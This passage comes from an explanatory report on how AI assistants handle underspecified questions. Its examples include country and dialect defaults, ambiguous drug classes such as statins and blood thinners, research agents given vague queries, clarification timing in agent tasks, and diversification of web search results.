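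A dialect's prestige affects how much text is written in it. People who speak a respected dialect are more likely to use it online, while speakers of a stigmatised one may switch to another dialect or language. Eida and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which poor support for Sa'idi gives its speakers another reason to avoid it online, which leaves less text for training the next model.

An assistant may still rely on a default after the user has supplied the missing fact. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants with long chat histories can find details that matter to a new question. For example, a user who asks for a reliable mobile carrier may have revealed their country in an old conversation about something else. Most such systems search for past chats on a similar topic, so they miss it. On the 895 hardest questions, which depended on age, location,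 religion or culture, a standard search returned a relevant conversation in its top five results less than 1% of the time. The researchers chose relevant chats that looked unlike the question, so everyday performance should be better.

### A wider tilt towards Western users

Default answers also make assumptions about users beyond their country and language variety. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer questions whose answers depend on who is asking, without giving it any background on the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. The answers appeared to best suit people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

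This evidence is suggestive at most, because one model was rating another. People who rated some of the same answers agreed moderately with Gemini about age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly about income (0.28), and there were just 25 questions for each. Malaviya and colleagues say that the conclusion needs closer agreement between people and models.

A study of 1,881 questions gives firmer evidence that tests without context can hide a bad default. It compared pairs of models, with other language models as judges. With no background about the user, the judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When only the judges were given details of an imagined user, such as budget or expertise, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. When the models writing the answers were given the details too, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32%.

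Human judges' preferences changed less than those of the model judges. On a smaller set of questions, they slightly preferred Gemini whether or not they knew about the user, and switched to GPT-4o only when the models answering the questions had the same information. The model judges may have changed so suddenly because they tend to treat each stated detail as a requirement to check. But any judge, human or model, who doesn't know that the user lives in Canada has no reason to mark down an answer about US tax.

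### Who bears the cost

Wrong defaults most affect people whose language doesn't match the country they live in. A Chinese speaker who works in Munich may ask about overtime in Chinese and receive an account of Chinese labour law. They could then look for an agency that doesn't exist in Germany or overlook a German benefit. Wang and Suresh note that immigrants, international students and diaspora communities often ask in one country's language about another country's rules.

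A newcomer, like the carer who thinks all blood thinners are the same, is unlikely to notice the mistake. English speakers outside the United States face the same risk with fewer warning signs, because an American answer is in their own language and may use legal terms that also exist in their own country's law.

Assuming the wrong language variety usually does less harm than assuming the wrong country's law, and the harm is easier to see. In one ALBA example, language experts gave 4 out of 5 to a correct explanation of "crocodile tears" that slipped into Brazilian Portuguese, and 1 out of 5 to one that got the meaning wrong. Losing a point for the wrong variety seems about right for a single reply, but the harm adds up for a Portuguese teacher who has to correct every worksheet an assistant produces.

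### The case for defaults

A default is often right. Brazil has over 200 million people and Portugal about 10 million, so an assistant that knows only that a user wants Portuguese should expect them to want the Brazilian variety. Standard Arabic is a sensible default for a formal letter, even for someone who speaks Sa'idi at home. Trying to match a user's dialect can go wrong. Eida and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers of several varieties of English found that GPT models exaggerated features of their speech in a way that felt like mockery.

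A user's language is also some evidence of where they live, but it is stronger for some languages than others. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China, whereas English is the everyday language of several countries and an official language in dozens. Models can therefore reasonably commit to a country more readily in Chinese than in English, as they did when they weren't required to give a single answer. Other evidence can outweigh the language. If a German bank's assistant receives a question in Chinese about tax on savings, the user almost certainly needs German rules.

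Wang and Suresh accept that frequent questions would burden users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. They recommend treating the language of a question as only a weak sign of the country. When the rules depend on location, they recommend asking for it or stating which place the answer covers. An assistant that answers the worker in Munich from Chinese law could begin with "These are the rules in mainland China. If you work somewhere else, tell me where, because overtime rules differ."

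## What goes wrong when a question names a class of drugs?

An assistant that assumes the wrong drug can injure the user, whereas the user may lose money if it assumes the wrong country. Drug classes are also a good test case because regulators publish the facts for each drug, so anyone can check which statements hold for the whole class.

### Statins, blood thinners and painkillers

Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down some statins. More of the drug then reaches the blood, which raises the risk of muscle damage. The US Food and Drug Administration lists simvastatin and atorvastatin among the affected drugs. People on simvastatin should avoid the juice, while the US label for atorvastatin warns only against drinking more than 1.2 litres a day. Pravastatin, rosuvastatin and fluvastatin don't depend on that enzyme, so people who take them can drink grapefruit juice.

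"Blood thinner" covers drugs that work in different ways. Anticoagulants, such as warfarin and apixaban, slow the chemical reactions that form a clot. Antiplatelet drugs, such as clopidogrel and low-dose aspirin, stop platelets in the blood from sticking together. People on warfarin need regular blood tests and a fairly steady intake of vitamin K, which is found in leafy vegetables. Neither requirement applies to apixaban or clopidogrel.

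"Painkiller" is even broader. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and the FDA advises against it from about the 20th week of pregnancy unless a doctor recommends it. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is easier on the stomach, but an overdose can destroy the liver.

| Class | Holds for the whole class | Depends on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Statins | Report unexplained muscle pain or weakness to a doctor | Whether grapefruit juice is safe |
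| Blood thinners | They make bleeding more likely; tell a surgeon or dentist about them; don't stop them without medical advice | Whether vitamin K matters, whether blood tests are needed, what to do about a missed dose |
| Painkillers | Keep to the dose on the packet; check that no other medicine contains the same ingredient | Whether they suit someone who has a stomach ulcer, is pregnant or takes a blood thinner |

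An assistant can state anything in the middle column right away, without knowing which drug the user means. It makes a mistake when it presents a statement from the last column as true of the whole class. For example, "statins interact with grapefruit" is true of only some statins.

Some questions name two classes of drugs, but the specific drug may matter in only one of them. The answer to "can I take a painkiller with my blood thinner?" depends largely on the painkiller. Ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk with any blood thinner. Paracetamol is usually safer, although taking it every day can strengthen the effect of warfarin. The assistant can say this without asking which drugs the user means.

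### Guessing from the end of a drug's name

Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates their class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far language models rely on these endings by asking ten models about fictitious drugs such as "dimicillin", which join an invented beginning to a real ending. The models often treated these names as real drugs of the class the ending suggested, and did so more than with wholly invented words such as "dimiglimto".

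The researchers then measured how much of a model's response to 653 real drugs came from the ending alone. For each drug, they compared the probability that the model gave to the right answer for three versions of the name:

(p(invented beginning, real ending) − p(all invented)) / (p(real name) − p(all invented))

A score near 1 means that the model's choice depends almost entirely on the ending of the drug's name. When three small open models had to pick a drug's definition from a list, the ending was the main influence for 120 to 206 of the drugs, depending on the model. But when asked to explain their choices for 70 such drugs, each model mentioned the ending in at most three cases.

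A model that relies on the ending of a drug's name can identify the class correctly but still be wrong about the drug. One of the three, OLMo 3 7B, described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. The same shortcut could lead a model to apply simvastatin's grapefruit warning to pravastatin, though Mo and colleagues didn't test that. In the definition task, OLMo relied more on endings for drugs that were rare in its training data, so this kind of mistake is probably less likely for a common statin than for an obscure cancer drug. The method can't be used on many leading commercial models because it needs access to a model's internal probabilities. Endings also can't explain mistakes about blood thinners as a group, because "warfarin", "apixaban" and "clopidogrel" have no ending in common.

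### Sources that name only the group

Models also confuse a group with its members when they read a source. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats, or which disease makes it unsafe, and gave them a passage about the drug. Some passages named the exact disease, some named only its family ("diabetes" for type 1 diabetes), and some named neither. When a passage named only the family, models often picked a related disease instead of saying they couldn't tell. Across three models, these passages lowered accuracy on questions about what a drug treats by 8.2 percentage points compared with no passage.

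The same team examined this more closely in a companion study, *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), which calls it "category-level answering from deficient evidence". Family-only passages made the models 13.8 points less likely to choose "not enough information to tell" than passages that named neither did, after allowing for how the models answered without a passage. About half of the extra answers were wrong. In one case the passage said that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, and the recorded answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models chose some kind of bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 100%.

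Instructing the models to decline when a passage named only a broad category didn't fix this. They declined 15 percentage points more often when the passage named only the drug family, but also 14 points more often when it named neither the answer nor its family, and 9 points more often when it contained the answer. The models became more cautious in general but no better at recognising a category.

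The test used families of diseases, so its results apply to drug classes only by analogy. It also overstates how well models find the right group, because most of the wrong options were closely related to the right one. In a smaller test without options, no model identified the exact disease from a passage that gave only the family, and between 17.5% and 45% of the answers repeated the family name. Such an answer is true but not specific, like telling a patient that some statins interact with grapefruit. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

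*LABEL* also gives a practical reason to find out the drug's name. Wikipedia articles named 20% of the sampled diseases that a drug treats but only 10% of those that make it unsafe, while FDA labels named about 23% of each. When the label contained the safety fact, giving models a passage from it in place of ordinary prose raised their accuracy from 40% to 56%. But each label covers one product, so an assistant can't look up the right one for "my blood thinner".

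### An agent that asks for the missing details

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, built an agent that sits between the patient and a chatbot. It decides what to ask from a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts:

1. It lists the answers that fit what the patient has said.
2. It looks for undisclosed facts, such as another symptom, that would separate those answers.
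3. It asks about them in yes-or-no questions and crosses out every answer that conflicts with a reply.
4. It passes the original question and the new facts to the chatbot, or declines if the graph supports neither a single answer nor a coherent group of them.

The language model words the questions and writes the final reply, but it doesn't choose what to ask.

The main test used 1,034 simulated patients, each with some symptoms withheld. Five chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, diagnosed them in three ways: directly, after rephrasing the question, and with the agent's help. The table shows how often the top diagnosis was right, averaged over the five chatbots.

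| Method | Right broad category | Exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 79.1% | 3.5% |
| Rephrase, then answer | 79.7% | 4.9% |
| Ask through the agent | 89.5% | 66.0% |

Rephrasing hardly helped, because it can't recover a fact that the patient never mentioned. The visible symptoms usually pointed to the right group of illnesses, but the withheld ones mattered for choosing among the illnesses in that group. Similarly, a patient who asks about "my statin" has named the class of drug, and rewording the question won't reveal which statin they take.

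Part of the gap comes from how the test was set up. The other two methods weren't allowed to ask anything, so the comparison measures how much the missing facts help, but gives little evidence about whether the agent asks better questions than a chatbot would. Three respiratory illnesses made up 68% of the cases, and a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29% of the time, well above any chatbot without the agent. The simulated patients also answered every question correctly. A carer who guesses at the name of a drug could easily get it wrong, and one wrong reply can make the agent rule out the right diagnosis.

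In a second test, on whether a food was safe for a patient, the agent asked an average of about six questions. The agent improved accuracy for all five chatbots, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it missed 26 unsafe foods, while the direct answers missed 5. The chatbots already had the patient's details when they answered directly, so any gain came from the facts in the graph rather than the questions. Abbasian and colleagues suggest that a future version could check health records first and question the patient only if the records don't settle the matter. If the patient's prescriptions were on file, the agent wouldn't need to ask about the statin.

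### Do current models ask?

The usual measure is HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, which OpenAI released in 2025. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most informative part of it. Medicines are a common subject, accounting for 729 of the 3,692 conversations classified in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026).

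Scores by theme are harder to find than overall scores. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that a small medical model scored 71.7 for context-seeking, 81.7 for emergency referrals and 74.0 overall. The context-seeking criteria also cover other qualities of a reply, so 71.7 isn't the percentage of cases in which the model asked when it should have. Newer models don't always score higher. On the benchmark's mental health conversations, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 an overall score of 0.591, below the 0.620 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

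Other tests had worse results. *LiveMedBench* (February 2026) found that even the best models frequently gave advice without first gathering missing information. The questions in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) are closer to the painkiller example because they are about doses of over-the-counter medicines. Models did worst when dosing information was missing. Their accuracy on those questions averaged 43.4% but ranged from 19.4% to 77.8% depending on the model.

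OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that, in physicians' judgment, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than older models did. It also failed less often than physicians who wrote their own replies. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and gives no figure for the difference. The comparison with physicians still shows that experts, too, answer written questions without asking for details they need.

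Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites MediQ, an earlier benchmark in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. One likely cause is that models often stop asking before they have enough information to settle the answer, as Huang and colleagues found.

### When the user can't name the drug

Some users, like the carer described earlier, can't answer "which blood thinner?" Even someone who understands the question may have the pills only in a weekly organiser, without the labelled boxes.

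It is better to ask about something the user can see. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), a medical expert answered patients' questions that left out something about their situation. In 36 of 171 responses, the expert gave a description that would help the patient identify the missing detail. The expert asked for clarification in only four. An assistant could tell the carer, "The name is on the pharmacy label, often in small print under the brand name." If there is no box, it could ask whether the father has regular blood tests to adjust his dose. A yes would suggest warfarin, but not with enough certainty to base a dose on.

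Software can also detect when a name isn't specific enough. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a pharmacy assistant that compares the customer's words with a database and is meant to ask for more detail when several entries match. "Blood thinner" would match many entries and "apixaban" only one, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on the language model to detect ambiguity.

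If the assistant can't find out the drug's name, it can give advice that is safe for everyone taking a drug in the class. This works well for grapefruit juice. Advising patients not to drink it until they've checked which statin they take protects those on simvastatin, while those on pravastatin only miss a glass of juice. The approach works badly when every option is dangerous for someone. Before an operation, a patient who keeps taking a blood thinner may bleed and one who stops may have a stroke, and the right timing depends on the drug and the operation. Advice that sounds cautious can also be wrong for everyone. Telling all patients on blood thinners to give up leafy vegetables would needlessly restrict those on apixaban, and could make the dose wrong for those on warfarin, who need to keep their intake of these vegetables steady.

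A pharmacist can look up the prescription, identify a loose tablet and check it against the patient's other medicines, none of which the assistant can normally do. But the pharmacy may be closed, and a user who is told "ask your pharmacist" every time will stop asking the assistant. Referral is most useful when the user can't find the drug's name and no single piece of advice is safe for every drug in the class, as with a missed dose or an upcoming operation.

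These responses work best together. To the carer whose father would like wine with dinner, an assistant could reply: "Heavy drinking is risky with any blood thinner. Whether a glass is all right depends on which blood thinner he takes and his health. What name is on the box? If you can't find it, I'd hold off tonight and ring the pharmacy tomorrow." The carer can act on this without answering the question.

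### Urgent cases

Even a good clarifying question sometimes wastes time. A user might write that their mother takes blood thinners and has just hit her head. She needs emergency care whichever drug it is, because any of them can make a small bleed in the skull serious. The assistant should say so in its first sentence. Hospital staff will want to know which drug she takes, so in the next sentence the assistant can tell the user to bring the packet if finding it won't delay them.

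A user who reports an overdose of "painkillers" may have taken paracetamol. Someone who has taken too much of it can feel well for a day or more while their liver is failing, and the antidote works best within about eight hours. If the assistant asks which painkiller and how many, then waits for an answer, a user who feels fine may leave without replying. The assistant should first tell them to contact a poison centre or emergency services immediately, even if they have no symptoms, and then ask which painkiller they took.

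In both cases something has already happened, whereas someone wondering about grapefruit or wine can wait. A question's wording doesn't always show whether something has happened. "Is it dangerous to take too many painkillers?" could come from a student or from someone who took them an hour ago, so the assistant should open with what to do if anyone has taken too many, which a student can read in a few seconds.

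## What does an unstated choice cost later in a task?

A wrong guess about grapefruit spoils one answer, but in a longer task, such as a research report or a data analysis, an assistant chooses early and builds on that choice. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters and the agent assumed calendar ones. That choice determines which records the agent collects, and so every total and trend it calculates from them. Each later step can be correct given the choice, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. The column headings may not reveal it either, because Q1 to Q4 can mean fiscal or calendar quarters.

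### Research agents and vague questions

Deep research agents search the web repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what happens when the user's question leaves something out. They first had three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, use an agent called DR Tulu for their own work for two weeks. When a report missed what a researcher wanted, the researcher rewrote the question and resubmitted it until satisfied. This produced 176 pairs of first and final questions in which the final question included information missing from the first.

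In 45% of the pairs, the first question lacked scope, such as a time period, place or population. In 37% it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison. These figures come from three people and cover only questions that failed at the first attempt, so they don't show how often users leave out such details.

The team then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of detail from three existing sets of research questions, and two of the researchers checked the results. When the model removed a precise term, it often substituted a broader category. One rewrite changed "NSAIDs", the group of drugs that includes ibuprofen, to "pain relievers", and another changed the name of a species to "a fungus".

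Three agents answered both versions of each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the need in the original, complete question. In the table, "vague" means the question was missing every applicable kind of detail.

| Agent | ResearchQA, complete | ResearchQA, vague | ScholarQA-Bench, complete | ScholarQA-Bench, vague | DeepResearch Bench, complete | DeepResearch Bench, vague |
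|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The scores fell by between 26% and 65%. Most real questions are less vague than these, since only 21% of the real pairs lacked more than one kind of information. Removing only one kind of detail lowered scores less. DR Tulu, for example, scored 0.57 on ResearchQA when only the technical terms were obscured. Removing preferences usually lowered scores the least.

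Vague questions hurt the citations much less than the answers. For the two agents that cite their sources, Wen and colleagues checked whether each cited document supported its claim. DR Tulu's share of supporting citations was 50.5% with complete questions and 50.9% with vague ones. GPT-5.4's fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, and neither change was statistically significant. A report can therefore be as well sourced as usual and still answer the wrong question. The check did not cover claims without citations.

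One question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a mist after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A surgeon would notice the change of subject, but a parent might think the figures applied to their child.

Some omissions did no harm. When the words about severity were removed from a question about how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe eczema, the answer still got full marks because it covered the same mechanisms. By the two-part test at the start of this report, the question was not underspecified even without those words.

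When questions were vague, the agents took fewer search terms from the user's question and used more that didn't appear in the question, their earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training. Part of the shift is automatic, because a vague question has fewer specific words to reuse. The agents also moved between aspects of the topic more often and found more new documents, but their later searches didn't use more of what they had found. More searching was unlikely to help, since only the user knew the missing detail.

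### Did stating an assumption make the answers worse?

The agents' responses often didn't acknowledge that anything was missing from the question. On the vaguest questions, Tongyi neither asked for clarification nor stated an assumption in 80% to 93% of responses, depending on the question set. The range was 55% to 74% for GPT-5.4 and 48% to 87% for DR Tulu. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, more than any chat model in Su and Cardie's tests. Tongyi and DR Tulu asked in 2% or fewer.

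Wen and colleagues also compared responses that stated an assumption with responses that showed no awareness that details were missing. The responses that stated an assumption lost more quality in three of the four conditions (the four were each of three kinds of missing detail alone, and all three together). A developer might conclude that agents should not state their assumptions.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because agents may notice a missing detail mainly when it is serious. Suppose that 100 questions each lose 0.5 points from a missing detail and another 100 each lose 0.2. The agent notices the missing detail and states an assumption in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its average loss is then 0.44 points when it states an assumption and 0.32 when it doesn't, even though stating assumptions didn't affect any answer. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation themselves.

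The two groups of responses also came from different mixtures of questions. DR Tulu stated an assumption for 51% of the vaguest DeepResearch Bench questions but about 13% of those in the other two sets. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, though it probably doesn't explain the result, since scores fell less on DeepResearch Bench than on ResearchQA. A fair test would have the same agent answer the same questions with and without stating its assumption.

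The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption. A report that opens with "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" gets the same low mark as one that covers the lungs without comment, but it lets the user correct the assumption after one sentence. Without that sentence, the user has to read a long document, work out why it seems wrong and guess what their request left out.

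### Conversations that don't recover

Noticing a wrong assumption helps only if the assistant can then correct it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into fragments. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more detail per message. The conversation ends when the model gets the right answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

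The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the details arrived gradually than when they had the full instruction at the start. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the reworded details in a single message scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same problem more than doubled.

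In the programming and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored an average of 30.9 out of 100, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Laban and colleagues think that early answers contain guesses about the missing details, and that these guesses conflict with what the user later reveals. The comparison can't prove this, because some problems may both lead to early answers and be hard to get right.

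Better evidence comes from a test in which the user repeated every detail in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the details arrived gradually and 76.6 after the final summary. It scored 90.9 when it received the same fragments in one message with no earlier conversation. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so the earlier exchange, including its own attempts, must have lowered its score. Models also seem to keep material from old guesses. When they eventually wrote a correct program, it was 27% longer than a correct program written from the full instruction.

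A correction may therefore recover less than it seems to. The worked example about Portuguese used a score of 8 points out of 10 for a user who corrects a stated assumption, which may be too generous for a complicated program but is more plausible for translation. When Laban and colleagues gave two models a German document two sentences at a time, the quality of the English didn't fall noticeably, because the models could translate each part separately. For tasks that can't be divided like this, the researchers recommend that users start a new conversation and put everything they have said into one message.

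The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that leading models still do worse when details arrive gradually. They also trained several small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so training can reduce the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models are able to do the tasks but fail because they misread what the user intends.

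### How late can a question still help?

An agent that works alone can make dozens of decisions before anyone sees the result. To find out how long a clarification stays useful, Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks with a detail missing and supplied the detail at different points. They measured each point relative to the number of steps the agent normally needed with the complete instruction. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs, and the agents couldn't ask for the missing detail.

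The table shows the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told exactly what to deliver, and a missing input means it hasn't been told which data to use.

| Task and missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
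| Using online tools, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30%, about three quarters of that benefit was gone. One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis, which is an underspecified category. All three models that attempted it chose JSON, a format meant mainly for programs, when the user wanted CSV, a plain table. Agents that learned this at 10% produced CSV from the beginning. When they learned it halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five steps of work, and by 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

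According to the paper's abstract, a clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none, but the results clearly support this only for missing inputs in the tool tasks. In code repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Each of these figures is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In a third set of tasks, which imitated office work, timing hardly mattered because the agents usually failed even with full information.

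Agents tend to ask late when they choose the timing themselves. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agents to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was unclear, most of these questions came after the agent had chosen a direction.

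A separate check for missing information may help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a coding system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that separates this check from writing code. The system solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified programming tasks, while a standard single agent solved 61.2%.

### One dataset, 150 analysts

The problems an unstated choice causes are easiest to see when many agents do the same job. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund. The agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, worked separately on six questions, including "Did daily trading volume change over time?"

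Trading volume can mean the number of shares that change hands or their value in dollars. Of 150 agents that estimated how a fund's volume had changed, 90 measured dollars and found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both results are correct because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so fewer shares could be worth more money. The agents within each group agreed closely, and the choice of measure explained 95% of the variation among the estimates. Another question specified its measure, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, and every agent found a decline of similar size.

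The user's choice of model can affect the result. Opus agents measured dollars 80% of the time, while Sonnet agents did so half the time. For a question about market efficiency, all the Opus agents used one statistical test and 87% of the Sonnet agents used another.

AI reviewers sent written comments on every report, but the spread of volume estimates stayed the same after the agents revised their work. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, which were split over how to measure volume. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. They seem to have copied the examples without working out which measure the question needed.

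Human researchers leave out important choices too. In a follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the same team had agents re-analyse ten published studies using every defensible method they could identify. The direction of the published results mostly held, but their statistical significance often didn't, and the published texts rarely mentioned the choices that mattered most. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes AI agents trying to repeat a study when neither the paper nor its supplement stated four decisions about whom to include and how to code their answers. The agents had to make those decisions themselves, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 people. The original researchers' archived code would have settled all four.

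### What a stated assumption can and can't repair

The trading agents were told to name and explain their measures, so most of them presumably did state their choice. But a reader who sees "we measure volume in dollars" has no reason to suspect that counting shares would reverse the result. Like the carer who doesn't know that blood thinners differ, the reader needs to learn that the choice matters as well as what it was. An agent could convey both by writing "Volume rose when measured in dollars, but may have fallen in shares."

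An agent can't do this for every choice. Gao and Xiao identified about 30 decisions in each agent's analysis, and a report that discussed them all would make the important ones hard to find. In the volume question, one sentence on whether to measure volume in dollars or shares would have covered nearly all the disagreement. An agent can find the choices that matter by running the analysis both ways, which often takes little compute.

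It also matters when the assistant states its choice. If the user learns only at the end of a 30-step job that the table covers the wrong quarters, the work is already wasted. Stating the quarters in an opening plan could have saved those steps.

Notes also get lost when people reuse the work. A manager may copy one figure from the report into a presentation without the introduction. Labelling the column "Fiscal Q1" or the chart "Dollar volume" keeps the assumption with the figure, so a colleague who never saw the original request can still tell what it means.

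## When does answering for every member work?

Labels matter even more when an assistant gives several answers at once, because the user has to find the one that applies. Web search engines met this problem long before chat assistants did. Someone who searches for "UPS" may be tracking a parcel, buying an uninterruptible power supply or looking for the University of Puget Sound, and one page of results can cover all three. Search researchers call this result diversification. Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff describe the goal as a ranked list that covers the query completely without excessive redundancy in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, a report on a shared test for search systems.

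### How a search engine mixes its results

The engine first needs a probability for each reading. *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (Capannini, Perego and colleagues, 2011) estimates it from records of past searches. If people who type "leopard" often go on to type "leopard mac OS X", "leopard tank" or "leopard pictures", the query probably has several readings, and the relative frequency of each longer query is used to estimate the share of users who intend that reading.

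The engine then picks pages. A formula from Agrawal and colleagues, which Capannini and colleagues adapt, gives the probability that a set of pages satisfies the user:

Σ P(c) × (1 − Π (1 − V(d, c)))

Here P(c) is the probability of reading c, and V(d, c) is the chance that page d satisfies someone with that reading. The product Π over the chosen pages is the chance that none of them satisfies the user. Each extra page about the same reading therefore adds less than the one before.

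Suppose 70% of people who type "UPS" want the parcel company, 20% want a power supply and 10% want the university. Suppose also that each page satisfies 60% of the people looking for its subject. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows the share of people each kind of page would newly satisfy at each position, if the search engine always picks the page that adds the most.

| Position | Parcel page adds | Power supply page adds | University page adds | Engine picks |
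|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.42** | 0.12 | 0.06 | Parcel |
| 2 | **0.17** | 0.12 | 0.06 | Parcel |
| 3 | 0.07 | **0.12** | 0.06 | Power supply |
| 4 | **0.07** | 0.05 | 0.06 | Parcel |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | **0.06** | University |

*Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) reports that a leading search engine returned results in this order in late 2007, though the paper omits a few to keep the example short. It explains the third result the same way. By then most of the parcel customers have found what they need, so people who want a power supply may be the largest group still looking.

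A dominant reading can still crowd out the others. Capannini and colleagues note that if the available pages serve the main reading poorly, the formula keeps adding pages for that reading and may never reach a rarer one. Their own method gives each reading a share of the results in proportion to its probability. The xQuAD method of Santos, Macdonald and Ounis balances how well a page matches the original query against how well it serves aspects the list hasn't covered.

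### Scoring a mixed list

Clarke and colleagues also proposed a measure called α-nDCG, which became a standard way to score diversified results. A page earns credit for each reading or fact it covers, and the credit shrinks with repetition. The gain of the page at position k is

G(k) = Σ J(k, i) × (1 − α)^r

where J(k, i) is 1 if the page covers item i and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the number of earlier pages that covered the same item. With α = 0.5, the usual setting, a second page on the same item earns half as much as the first and a third earns a quarter. The measure then divides each gain by log₂(1 + k), because users are less likely to reach lower results, adds up the gains, and divides the total by the best total that any ordering could achieve.

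For "UPS", with one item for each of the three readings, the first three results could score as follows:

| First three results | Gains | Discounted total | α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, power supply, university | 1, 1, 1 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Parcel, parcel, power supply | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1.82 | 0.85 |
| Parcel, parcel, parcel | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.68 |

The second row is the order that came out best in the probability calculation, but it scores lower on α-nDCG than a list with one page per reading because α-nDCG, as Clarke and colleagues first applied it, treats every item as equally likely. A high score therefore means that a list serves people with rare readings well, not that it satisfies the most users. These two aims conflict here as they did in the translation example, where the best average left the minority worse off.

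### Ambiguous queries and faceted ones

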